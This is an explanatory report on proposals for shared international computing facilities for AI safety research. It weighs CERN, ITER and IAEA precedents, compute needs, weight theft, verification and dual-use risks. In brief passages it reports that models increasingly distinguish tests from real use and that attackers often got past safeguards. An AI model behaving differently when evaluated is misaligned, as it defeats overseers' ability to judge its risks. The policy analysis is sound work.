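# Joint international computing facilities for AI safety research: what CERN, ITER and the IAEA show about cooperation between rival powers

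## What would a joint computing facility for AI safety be?

A joint computing facility for AI safety would be a data centre, or a set of linked ones, that two or more states fund, govern or use together, where their researchers could study how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail and how to make them safer. Advocates mostly cite three bodies as proof that rival states can run something like it. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the United States, China, Russia, the European Union and others are building in southern France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

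A government invited to join would have to decide whether to put money, chips, models or staff into a machine that a rival also uses. It could reasonably contribute some of these and withhold others. Paying into a shared fund gives away very little, while sharing a copy of a leading AI model may give away most of what went into making it.

### Compute, training and model weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run or study AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Usage is untidy, because nearly the same letters also stand for speed. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reserves "FLOPs"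 for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. A machine has a speed and a training run has a size, and the two are connected by simple arithmetic:

operations available = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of use

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A modern chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years for such a run. A hundred thousand chips would need 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent. A research group with a thousand of the same chips could perform about 10^24 operations in that month, a hundredth of the total. The allocation of chips and hours at a shared facility therefore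 largely determines what a user could do there, whether beneficial or harmful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold each year since 2010. At that rate, a machine that could handle the largest runs when it opened would have a sixteenth of the necessary capacity two years later.

Training is the process that produces a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it in stages. In pre-training, developers feed a network of simple processing units billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with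 less computing power and more human labour. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. One answer takes far less computing power than training, though the gap has narrowed because much of the recent progress has come from letting models calculate for longer before they reply.

The connection strengths are the model's weights, a set of numbers that can be copied. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, explains why they are the obvious thing to steal. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief would also need chips and the model's architecture, its structural plan, which RAND thinks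 might be inferred from the weights.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a copy fits on a few portable drives. RAND argues that such large files make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Both points seem right, because a few terabytes are conspicuous on a well-watched network connection but easy to copy for someone with physical access to the storage. Copying also leaves the original file unaltered, as SecurityWeek points out, so the owner may never notice the loss. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

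### What safety researchers do

Much of AI safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities. Researchers give a model tasks such as finding flaws in software or answering laboratory questions about pathogens, and record how far it gets. After such tests, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk afterwards, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

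Other researchers study a model's inner workings. A model's rules come from training rather than being written by hand, so an engineer can have every number in a model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers working on this problem usually record and alter activity inside the network while it runs. They need the weights, or very deep access to them, because chatting with the model is not enough. This work may not need the newest model, according to an analysis of a "CERN for AI" by Chatham House, the London policy institute. That matters a good deal for rivals who would rather not show each other their best systems.

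Another kind of work is training models to behave as intended. Developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others, and they train models to refuse harmful requests. These methods have improved but are still not dependable. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

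Verification research develops ways to check claims that others make about AI systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of confirming or refuting a developer's claim to have trained a certain model on a certain dataset. Another example is a method for proving how much compute a training run used. States would need such tools before they could rely on an agreement about AI, much as they needed ways to measure nuclear tests before they could rely on limits on those tests.

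### A laboratory, a construction project and an inspectorate

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase and finds no consistent opinion about the organisation's form, function or purpose. Much of the confusion comes from treating CERN, ITER and the IAEA as the same kind of organisation.

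CERN is a shared laboratory founded on a binding treaty. Member states pay into one budget, and each has one vote on the council. A single organisation owns the machines and employs the people who run them, and scientists from many countries come to use them. An AI version would have its own data centre and technical staff. Chatham House adds that it would also need privileged access to private companies' models and the data behind them, because it would be unlikely to control the most capable systems itself. This requirement has no real counterpart in physics, where CERN builds the collider that its physicists need.

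ITER is a construction project whose members contribute mainly in kind, by having their own industries make components and shipping them to the site. Bucknall and colleagues class it with the cases in which rivals pool resources because the cost exceeds what any one of them would bear. In an AI facility built this way, one state might supply chips, another electricity and buildings, and a third software, or each might run a data centre at home and link it to the rest. Parliaments like this arrangement because the money stays with domestic firms. But every member then depends on equipment or code from a rival, and Bucknall and colleagues name hidden backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure as one of the risks of cooperation.

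The IAEA is relevant here as an inspectorate. Its safeguards check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States or companies own the reactors and the material, while inspectors visit, measure, and compare what they find with what the state has declared. An AI inspectorate would likewise own little compute and would check other people's data centres. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a proposal by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield for two separate bodies, an agency to monitor and verify and a "CERN for AI" to train leading models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that campaigners should push for the inspectorate instead, because the bottleneck is enforcement and more research will not change anybody's incentives.

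CERN and the IAEA are precedents for different kinds of cooperation. Decades of shared physics at CERN are not evidence that Beijing or Washington would admit inspectors to its data centres, nor is a successful IAEA inspection evidence that the two would work on the same machine. A joint facility would probably need elements of both, since its members would want research results and assurance that nobody was misusing the chips.

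### What states can share

Funding is the easiest thing to share, because a state can pay into a common fund without revealing anything about its own models or learning anything about another member's. The sums are still large. In its European plan, the International Center for Future Generations asks for €30–35 billion over three years for competitive compute alone.

Sharing machine time means letting researchers from other countries run their work on a country's chips, on site or over a network. Its value differs greatly between states. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A share in a common machine would give an American laboratory little that it could not get at home. The same share could be very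 valuable to a Chinese laboratory, because American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, and time on a chip partly substitutes for owning one.

Models are the most sensitive item, and their owners can grant different levels of access. An owner can let outsiders send questions to a model, let them run prepared experiments on it under supervision, or hand over the weights. Some safety work may require the weights. Chatham House reports a concern that researchers who design tests may need to copy a model, which would undermine the owner's commercial interests and might spread the model before it had been adequately tested. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly avoid this problem because a state can study them alongside a rival without giving anything away. In late 2025 they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the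 second update of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Findings include published results, test methods and research software. Governments share them most readily, though they are not always harmless. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the know-how that improves AI systems is not contained in a single file, as weights are, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it. Rival researchers working side by side in a joint facility therefore share more than its rules provide for, even if no model leaves the building.

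A state can share one of the four and withhold the rest. In 2024, thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked together on the interim international AI safety report. They jointly reviewed the published science, and no government had to open a data centre or hand over a model to take part.

### Three tests for any arrangement

A joint facility helps safety research only if it achieves more than its members would have achieved separately. Bucknall and colleagues see a case for a shared cluster because some safety experiments need very large computers, and the cluster could also be used to test the verification tools described above. But Chatham House raises the possibility that a new centre would draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need watching.

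Each member would want to check that the others were not using the chips to build a military system, and that the host state was not copying what visitors brought. Sharing helps a little. Bucknall and colleagues expect it to be harder for one party to make secret progress on a system that all the parties use. But a thorough check can itself expose secrets. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage lists as an unsolved problem how sceptical outsiders can verify that an AI system is safe without compromising its security.

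Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of governments and companies. Even if such a plan persuaded rivals to join, they might not stay, because a member that leaves keeps whatever its researchers have learned.

The tests conflict. A facility that held only published models would be fairly easy to join and inspect, but much of its research might be possible elsewhere. If it held the members' best models, it could do research that nobody else can, but each member would have a reason to steal the others' models.

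## What has been proposed, and what already exists?

Most published designs for a "CERN for AI" deal with distrust between rivals by excluding them. The founding members would be European states, middle powers or allies of the United States. The designs that would include everyone require much more, because governments would have to ban the largest training runs everywhere else, or competing developers would have to merge. The United States and China share no AI computing facility today. The largest computers that states share for AI work are in Europe, and neither country belongs to the body responsible for them.

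### One label for several institutions

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has reportedly found the "CERN for AI" label on 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. Some are publicly funded counterweights to commercial laboratories, and some aim to secure computing power for Europe. Others would create an international institute that tests models, or a joint project to build frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far). The difference between testing and building matters a great deal when the members are rivals, because a testing institute can work on models that anyone may download, while building frontier models creates a secret that members must keep from outsiders and perhaps from each other.

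Individual supporters differ in the same way. Chatham House reports that the computer scientist Gary Marcus wants safety research on a scale beyond any one firm or nation. Ian Hogarth, as chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, argued for research in a controlled, central place with no profit motive. Holger Hoos, a professor of computer science, hopes for a "beacon" that would draw talent from all over the world. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research and also for some equivalent of the IAEA. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.)

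RAND suggests comparing its five concepts using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that covers competitors, possible new entrants, suppliers, customers and substitutes. For an AI laboratory, this means asking who would sell it chips, who would use its results, and whether some company already does the work better. These questions are sensible, but they leave out whether a member could use what it learns against the others, which matters most between rivals.

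### Designs for states that already trust each other

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed European plan. The founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area states, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as trusted partners in the EU's research programme. The institution would study why models behave as they do and how to make them reliable, scale up promising approaches into leading systems, build applications for public problems, and work on hardware. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside groups, as at the American research agency ARPA, while in-house teams would do the work that needs tight security. A board of member countries' representatives would keep final control, and two independent expert boards would check the mission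 and the decisions to scale up or release a model.

The EU, the member countries and private companies would pay most of the €30–35 billion needed for the first three years, and the institution would earn some money by licensing technology and renting out computing time. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can set up under its own treaty.

A Joint Undertaking with corporate partners would differ from CERN in ways that some European researchers would not accept. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, lists six attributes that it thinks made CERN succeed, including an international treaty of its own, funding from public money only, and independence from industry, single states and the European Commission. The Joint Undertaking would lack at least the first two. It would probably be quicker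 to create because it needs no new treaty, but the United States and China are unlikely to join a body based on EU law.

Political interest in the idea dates from 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes her pledge to pool resources there, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". It is less clear what the council would study. Earlier proposals for a European "CERN for AI" covered only the use of AI in science and academia, according to the Centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. Helping biologists use AI is worthwhile, but it is different from studying how AI systems fail. The Centre's advice on RAISE, an EU project for AI in science, therefore asks for a central hub with its own computers and in-house teams, and for tiered access, so that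 fewer people can reach work with military or other dangerous uses.

The "bridge powers" blueprint proposes a wider membership and a more commercial purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) calls for mid-sized economies with AI skills and resources of their own to build frontier models together. Its 29 authors come from many institutions and include Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It argues that without such models, these states must either rely on American or Chinese systems or limit their use of AI. If they buy foreign systems, suppliers could copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they limit their use of AI, they fall behind economically and militarily.

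The case for pooling resources rests on the cost of training a model, which is the same however many countries use the result and is rising quickly. Running a model costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own users. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. At that price, the budget proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would buy one leading cluster in 2028, with some money left for staff and electricity. Keeping up after that would take more money every year.

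The blueprint may be too optimistic about researchers and computing power. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes researchers who grew up in Europe or India and now work in California, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. The blueprint's own chart for October 2025 shows the G7 countries other than the United States with computing power equal to 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The blueprint argues, however, that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France built models that came fairly close to the leading ones while spending less.

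The blueprint presents safety mainly as a selling point, because buyers in high-value industries want reliable AI. The partnership would protect its members from two competitors, the United States and China. It would treat them as partners only later, when its models would be useful "cards" in negotiations over AI.

Belfield (2024) proposes an allied project led by the United States as the last of four linked institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. First, national rules would require risk assessments for training runs above a threshold, which was about 10^26 FLOP at the time. An International AI Agency would check that states enforce such rules. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to states that pass the check. Finally, in the allied project, the United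 States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites.

The scheme depends on control of the chip supply. Belfield notes that many steps in making chips are each controlled by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government that wanted chips would therefore have few ways around the agreement. In principle, China could also obtain chips by accepting inspection, an option that today's export controls do not offer. It is uncertain whether Washington would honour such a bargain with its main rival.

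Belfield leaves "agreements with adversaries" to the fifth and last phase of the allied project, after a pilot, a gradual rise in investment and the absorption of the remaining projects. China would then be negotiating over a finished Western programme that it had no part in designing. The scheme also depends on more computing power continuing to produce better models. He says his scenarios would be much less compelling if this stopped being true, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

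Parts of an allied bloc are already taking shape. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is Washington's new term for AI.) The declaration sets up a security framework, and VOA mentions no shared laboratory. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings. China would probably object to an allied laboratory on the same grounds, even if the founders intended to invite it later.

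### One project for everyone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the most radical design, a consortium that would be the world's only advanced AI facility. Advanced development elsewhere would be illegal, and governments would enforce this through a worldwide ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) adds protections, including closed buildings, an isolated network, security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses. The consortium would recruit researchers from around the world to work on controlling very powerful systems, and would release a result only after showing that it was safe. Ordinary AI work below the computing limit could continue elsewhere.

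The paper cites CERN as a precedent for exclusivity because CERN keeps exclusive access to the world's largest particle physics laboratory. The comparison is weak because no law prevents another country from building its own collider, whereas MAGIC depends on every state giving up a capability that several already have, and on somebody checking that they have done so. MAGIC does remove the main reason to steal from a shared laboratory, since a thief could not lawfully use what he took, but this protection depends on how effective the ban is.

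Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) wrote *A Joint International AI Lab* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment sites where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a model for operating rules and decision-making. They compare a joint laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would race to build AGI by itself. They also consider how the laboratory should protect secret research details and what it should do if its work revealed a threat to global security. The analogy with biosafety suits accidents better than theft, because staff at a pathogen laboratory usually want to keep the pathogen in, whereas a joint AI laboratory would have to guard against some of its own members.

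Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes merging the existing frontier AI efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. This could end the race between those developers, whereas a new laboratory would leave them competing. But a merger looks harder than founding one, because companies would have to give up their independence and, presumably, much of their profit.

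| Design | Members | Purpose | Machine and weights | Place of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Central teams and outside groups; member countries keep final control | Outside, though membership tiers allow later widening |
| Bridge-powers blueprint | Mid-sized "bridge powers" | Frontier models and sovereignty | Pooled data centres, mostly on members' soil; guaranteed access for members | Competitors, later negotiating partners |
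| Belfield | United States, allies, companies | The largest training runs | Consolidated, heavily guarded sites | Agreements in the last phase |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Open to all states in principle | The only lawful advanced AI development | One closed site; release only after proof of safety | Inside, with their own large runs banned |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | States ready for close coordination | Managing the risks of highly advanced AI | Rules borrowed from high-containment laboratories | Cooperation in place of a national race |
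| Brundage | Existing frontier efforts | One secure, safe and transparent project | A single merged project | Competing efforts merge |

### The shared machines that exist

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC, is the closest existing equivalent to a joint computing facility for AI. The EU and participating European states use it to buy supercomputers together and share the computing time. Its largest machine for AI, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips and was running by November 2025, according to the bridge-powers blueprint. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, was due in 2026.

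JUPITER could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, assuming that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and the whole machine achieves 40 per cent of its top speed. It would have to turn away all its other users during that time, which a shared supercomputer can hardly do. The EU has set up AI Factories around such machines to give start-ups and academic researchers computing time and support. Petropoulos and colleagues regard these as useful but too small and scattered for frontier work, and point out that the programme has no targeted research strategy.

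The planned AI gigafactories are meant to close the gap in scale. As of November 2025, the EU intended to have five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, and its commitments to all these facilities exceeded €20 billion. One such site could match the largest training runs of 2025 but might not match those of 2030. Belfield calculates that, on past trends, a leading run could by then reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP and need tens of millions of H100-class chips. At the speed assumed above, all five gigafactories together would need about 30 years to complete such a run. Chips ten times as fast would cut this to three years, which is still too slow for a project that aims to lead.

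The EU is buying these machines mainly to make European industry and science more competitive, so safety researchers will get no priority and will have to apply for hours like everyone else. EuroHPC shows that states can jointly own AI computers and agree on who uses them. But most of its members already share a parliament, a court and a budget, and few of them see each other as military threats.

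### Testing together without a shared machine

National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, cooperate at lower cost. Several have formed an international network. In 2024, Belfield listed the participants as the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China was not among them, although its government had by then committed to setting up its own institute.

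In the network's first joint exercise, presented in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. The institutes could work on their own computers and compare results without any company having to hand over secrets. Later exercises tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Such exercises can show that two laboratories get different scores from the same test, which is worth knowing before anyone writes that test into an agreement. However, they reveal little about the unpublished models that worry governments most.

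The institutes are also small compared with the companies they test. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the main American federal testing body at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million. A leading computing cluster at 2025 prices would cost 200 times the American budget. Lee and Hedlin add that China still has no specialised, central body of this kind, because several ministries and agencies share the supervision of AI. If the network invited China to join, it would therefore have to decide which Chinese body to invite.

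Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss something similar between themselves. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would use talks around a summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, VOA reported a few days before the meeting. The emergency mechanism for serious incidents, which the two sides had discussed in September, was not yet operating, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out, so Washington might have little to pass on.

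In September 2026, Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, two members of Congress from California, proposed a bill that would go further. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, it would direct the administration to negotiate binding safeguards with China that cover model testing, independent audits and ways of verifying compliance. It would also remove legal barriers to narrowly defined discussions between American safety experts and their Chinese colleagues, and authorise $100 million for the American testing body, more than six times its present budget. The experts could not share proprietary technology, sensitive security information, or anything that would help someone copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so they would exchange methods without sharing the models themselves.

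Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with even less. Technical specialists from the two governments would meet regularly to share information and research on assessing AI models, and neither side would have to give anything up in return. Limits on what companies may release could come later, if some trust returned. Such an exchange needs no joint building and hardly any money. It could not support experiments that require thousands of chips, but it would show fairly quickly whether the two sides could agree on how to run a test.

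### Laboratory or inspectorate?

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became prominent in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed such a body for efforts to build superintelligence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution faded within a year. Many specialists expected a set of overlapping bodies instead, because AI raises too many different problems and involves too many kinds of actor for one institution. China has ambitions to build an alternative structure, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026).

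In September 2026, The Straits Times published a Reuters report titled *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. It describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. The recommendations do not include inspections of data centres, although "safeguards" is the IAEA's word for its own checks and could suggest that the experts had agreed on an inspectorate. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

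Campaigners who see enforcement as the main obstacle fear that a laboratory would distract from creating an inspectorate. They expect that any laboratory governments would fund would become one more developer, two or three generations behind the leaders. They see little chance of adoption for a version that would change the race, such as a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies. They would prefer a treaty that sets red lines, which no developer may cross, followed by a body to verify compliance. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for international oversight of some kind, which gives this plan more support than most.

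The argument works well against the European plans, whose main purpose is to catch up, but less well against the global ones. MAGIC would need inspectors to enforce its central rule, a ban on outside training runs. Belfield's scheme, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, directly links two bodies, a laboratory and an inspectorate. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing could import large numbers of chips, and the inspectorate would supervise the sharing of the laboratory's models. In these proposals, the laboratory is part of the reward for accepting inspection.

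Frazier offers a different reply in a paper for Lawfare. He describes a cycle in which research identifies a risk and leads to recommendations, regulation puts them into effect, and the remaining questions prompt new research. He thinks an international body is better placed than a national one to do the initial research. Chatham House makes a compatible point, listing auditing tools and robustness tests among the things that companies may undersupply and a common institution could provide. Inspectors would need both. But Chatham House sees such an institution as supplementing regulation, not replacing it.

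The nuclear record does not settle whether technical work or a political bargain should come first. The IAEA was founded in 1957, before states signed the NPT in 1968, although supporters of an inspectorate cite the two as a case in which states agreed on the rules and then built the institution. The agency had more than a decade to develop its methods before the treaty gave it its largest task. This is some evidence that technical work can usefully begin before a political bargain, though the IAEA was never a research laboratory of the kind now under discussion.

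Verification could be a problem for either body. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, the inspectorate would fail first, because its only purpose is to check compliance. A laboratory that held only published models could still open, since it would contain little worth diverting except the chips. American and Chinese engineers could use it to test verification methods on each other and find out how far Sacks is right. This is a narrower case for a laboratory than most of its advocates make, and it would not justify a machine built to train frontier models.

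## Which safety research needs large computers, and which of it could rivals share?

Most published AI research, including much of the work on safety, uses only a few chips. The main exception is research that has to repeat the training of a large model, and a computer big enough for that could also produce a capable new model. The research that rivals could share most easily needs little computing power. This weakens the usual case for a large joint facility, though a small one could still be justified.

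### Is compute what safety research lacks?

University researchers have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls unequal access to computing power a main driver of the gap between large companies and academic laboratories. But that judgement covers AI research in general, and safety research may have different needs.

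*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. Eight leading conferences accepted the papers between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four chips, and most used between one and eight. Only studies of pre-training used significantly more.

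This could mean that four chips are enough for good research. But four is also what a typical academic has, so many researchers may have chosen questions to fit their machines. A survey of accepted papers also leaves out the experiments that nobody could afford to start. Only about a sixth of the papers gave the number of chips, and when Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers, 46 per cent of the authors had used more chips than the paper reported.

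It is unclear how much better research becomes with more computing power. Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated modestly with the number of chips and more strongly with total computing speed. A later study of language-research papers reached the conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Well-equipped laboratories also tend to have more staff and better reputations, so neither correlation shows what extra chips would do for a small group.

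The United States and China already run public computers for AI research. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts the American pilot resource, NAIRR, at about 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second and a public platform in Beijing at about 3 × 10^18. According to Allen and Taufer, the American pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run its permanent successor. A joint machine of similar size would therefore give neither country anything entirely new.

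Access rules can matter as much as the size of the machine. In 2024, the smallest request that EuroHPC would consider for an AI project was about 1,000 times the computing power needed to fine-tune Alpaca, a well-known small model. That fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips. EuroHPC also let projects use only 10 per cent of their allocation to run finished models. Bas and Acelas objected that this limit hampers testing models and studying their inner workings, both of which consist largely of running finished models. A joint facility with rules like these would be a poor place for safety research.

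Safety researchers can lack access to frontier models as well as computing power. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that some work may be missing because researchers cannot access the most advanced systems. It recommends that companies waive their fees for poorer research groups and let outsiders examine models before release. Most academics rely on models that anyone can download, and Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were the most widely used. A government that built a data centre with 100,000 chips would still need the owner's consent to examine a leading closed model.

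*Expert Survey* gives the scarcity of skilled people as another possible reason for the lack of research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that time, money and good participants are the most direct constraints on studies of how people use AI or are harmed by it.

Researchers also lack agreed methods. For example, a model that has seen the test questions during training scores too high, and running the test on a faster computer does not correct the score.

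Compute is in short supply, but it is probably not the main shortage for most safety research. The case for a very large machine depends on a fairly small group of studies.

### From two chips to ten thousand

Some work on making models behave safely needs little computing hardware. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before they answer), ran all its experiments on two H100 chips. Researchers who test a model through its developer's online service need almost no chips of their own.

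Studying a large model from the inside takes more chips, because researchers have to load all its weights into the chips' memory. Llama 3.1 405B, the model that the safety institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least 11 chips. That is more than the typical academic's four but far fewer than a leading company's data centre has. Groups can also share such a machine remotely. Bas and Acelas describe an American project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that gives researchers access to the internal activity of large models without each group having to run its own copy.

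An experiment needs thousands of chips when it has to repeat the training itself. Suppose researchers want to know whether leaving dangerous biology out of the training data makes a model unable to help with weapons. They have to train at least two models, one with the material and one without it, and then repeat the comparison with larger models, because a result that holds for small ones may not hold for the systems that worry governments. The same is true of research into when during training a model starts to tell a test from real use.

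A worked example shows what a mid-sized joint facility could do. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each of which can perform 10^15 operations a second. This is close to the H100's speed, since Bas and Acelas list a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 9.9 × 10^19. If the facility achieves 40 per cent of its top speed, it delivers:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The facility could repeat a run of that size in:

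(2 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

A run 23 times as large, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 3.6 years. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold each year, they would be about 150 times bigger by the time this one finished. To finish it in three months, the facility would need about 148,000 chips.

The machine could run 2,500 research projects of the median size at once. It could also train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in two months, and that model would probably be better than GPT-4 because training methods have improved since 2023. A member with military aims might need even less time, because it could download an open-weight model and adapt it, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

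A facility that is useful for large safety experiments is therefore dual use, even if it is far below the frontier. A state with few chips of its own would be more tempted to misuse it than the United States would.

The operator could limit each user to 1,000 chips, which would stretch a GPT-4-sized run to about 580 days. The limit would also rule out the largest training experiments, the main reason for building such a big machine. It would work only if the operator could recognise a large run split into many small jobs.

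### Safety work that also raises capability

Even an honest user may produce something with military or commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer, makes models safer, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it also improves their performance. The two effects are hard to separate because raters reward answers that are useful as well as harmless.

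A rival who learns how to test a model thoroughly may also learn how to make its own model work better. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. One such technique, telling the model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks, and the developers of some reasoning models have since put it into those models' standing instructions.

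The overlap is wider than these two cases. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, observes that research into making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, which armies and companies want too. She adds that leaked test results might draw a competitor's attention to research it would otherwise have thought unpromising. Safety research is not therefore mainly capability research, but no facility that admitted "safety" projects could be sure that its members would use the results only for safety.

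### The Bucknall framework

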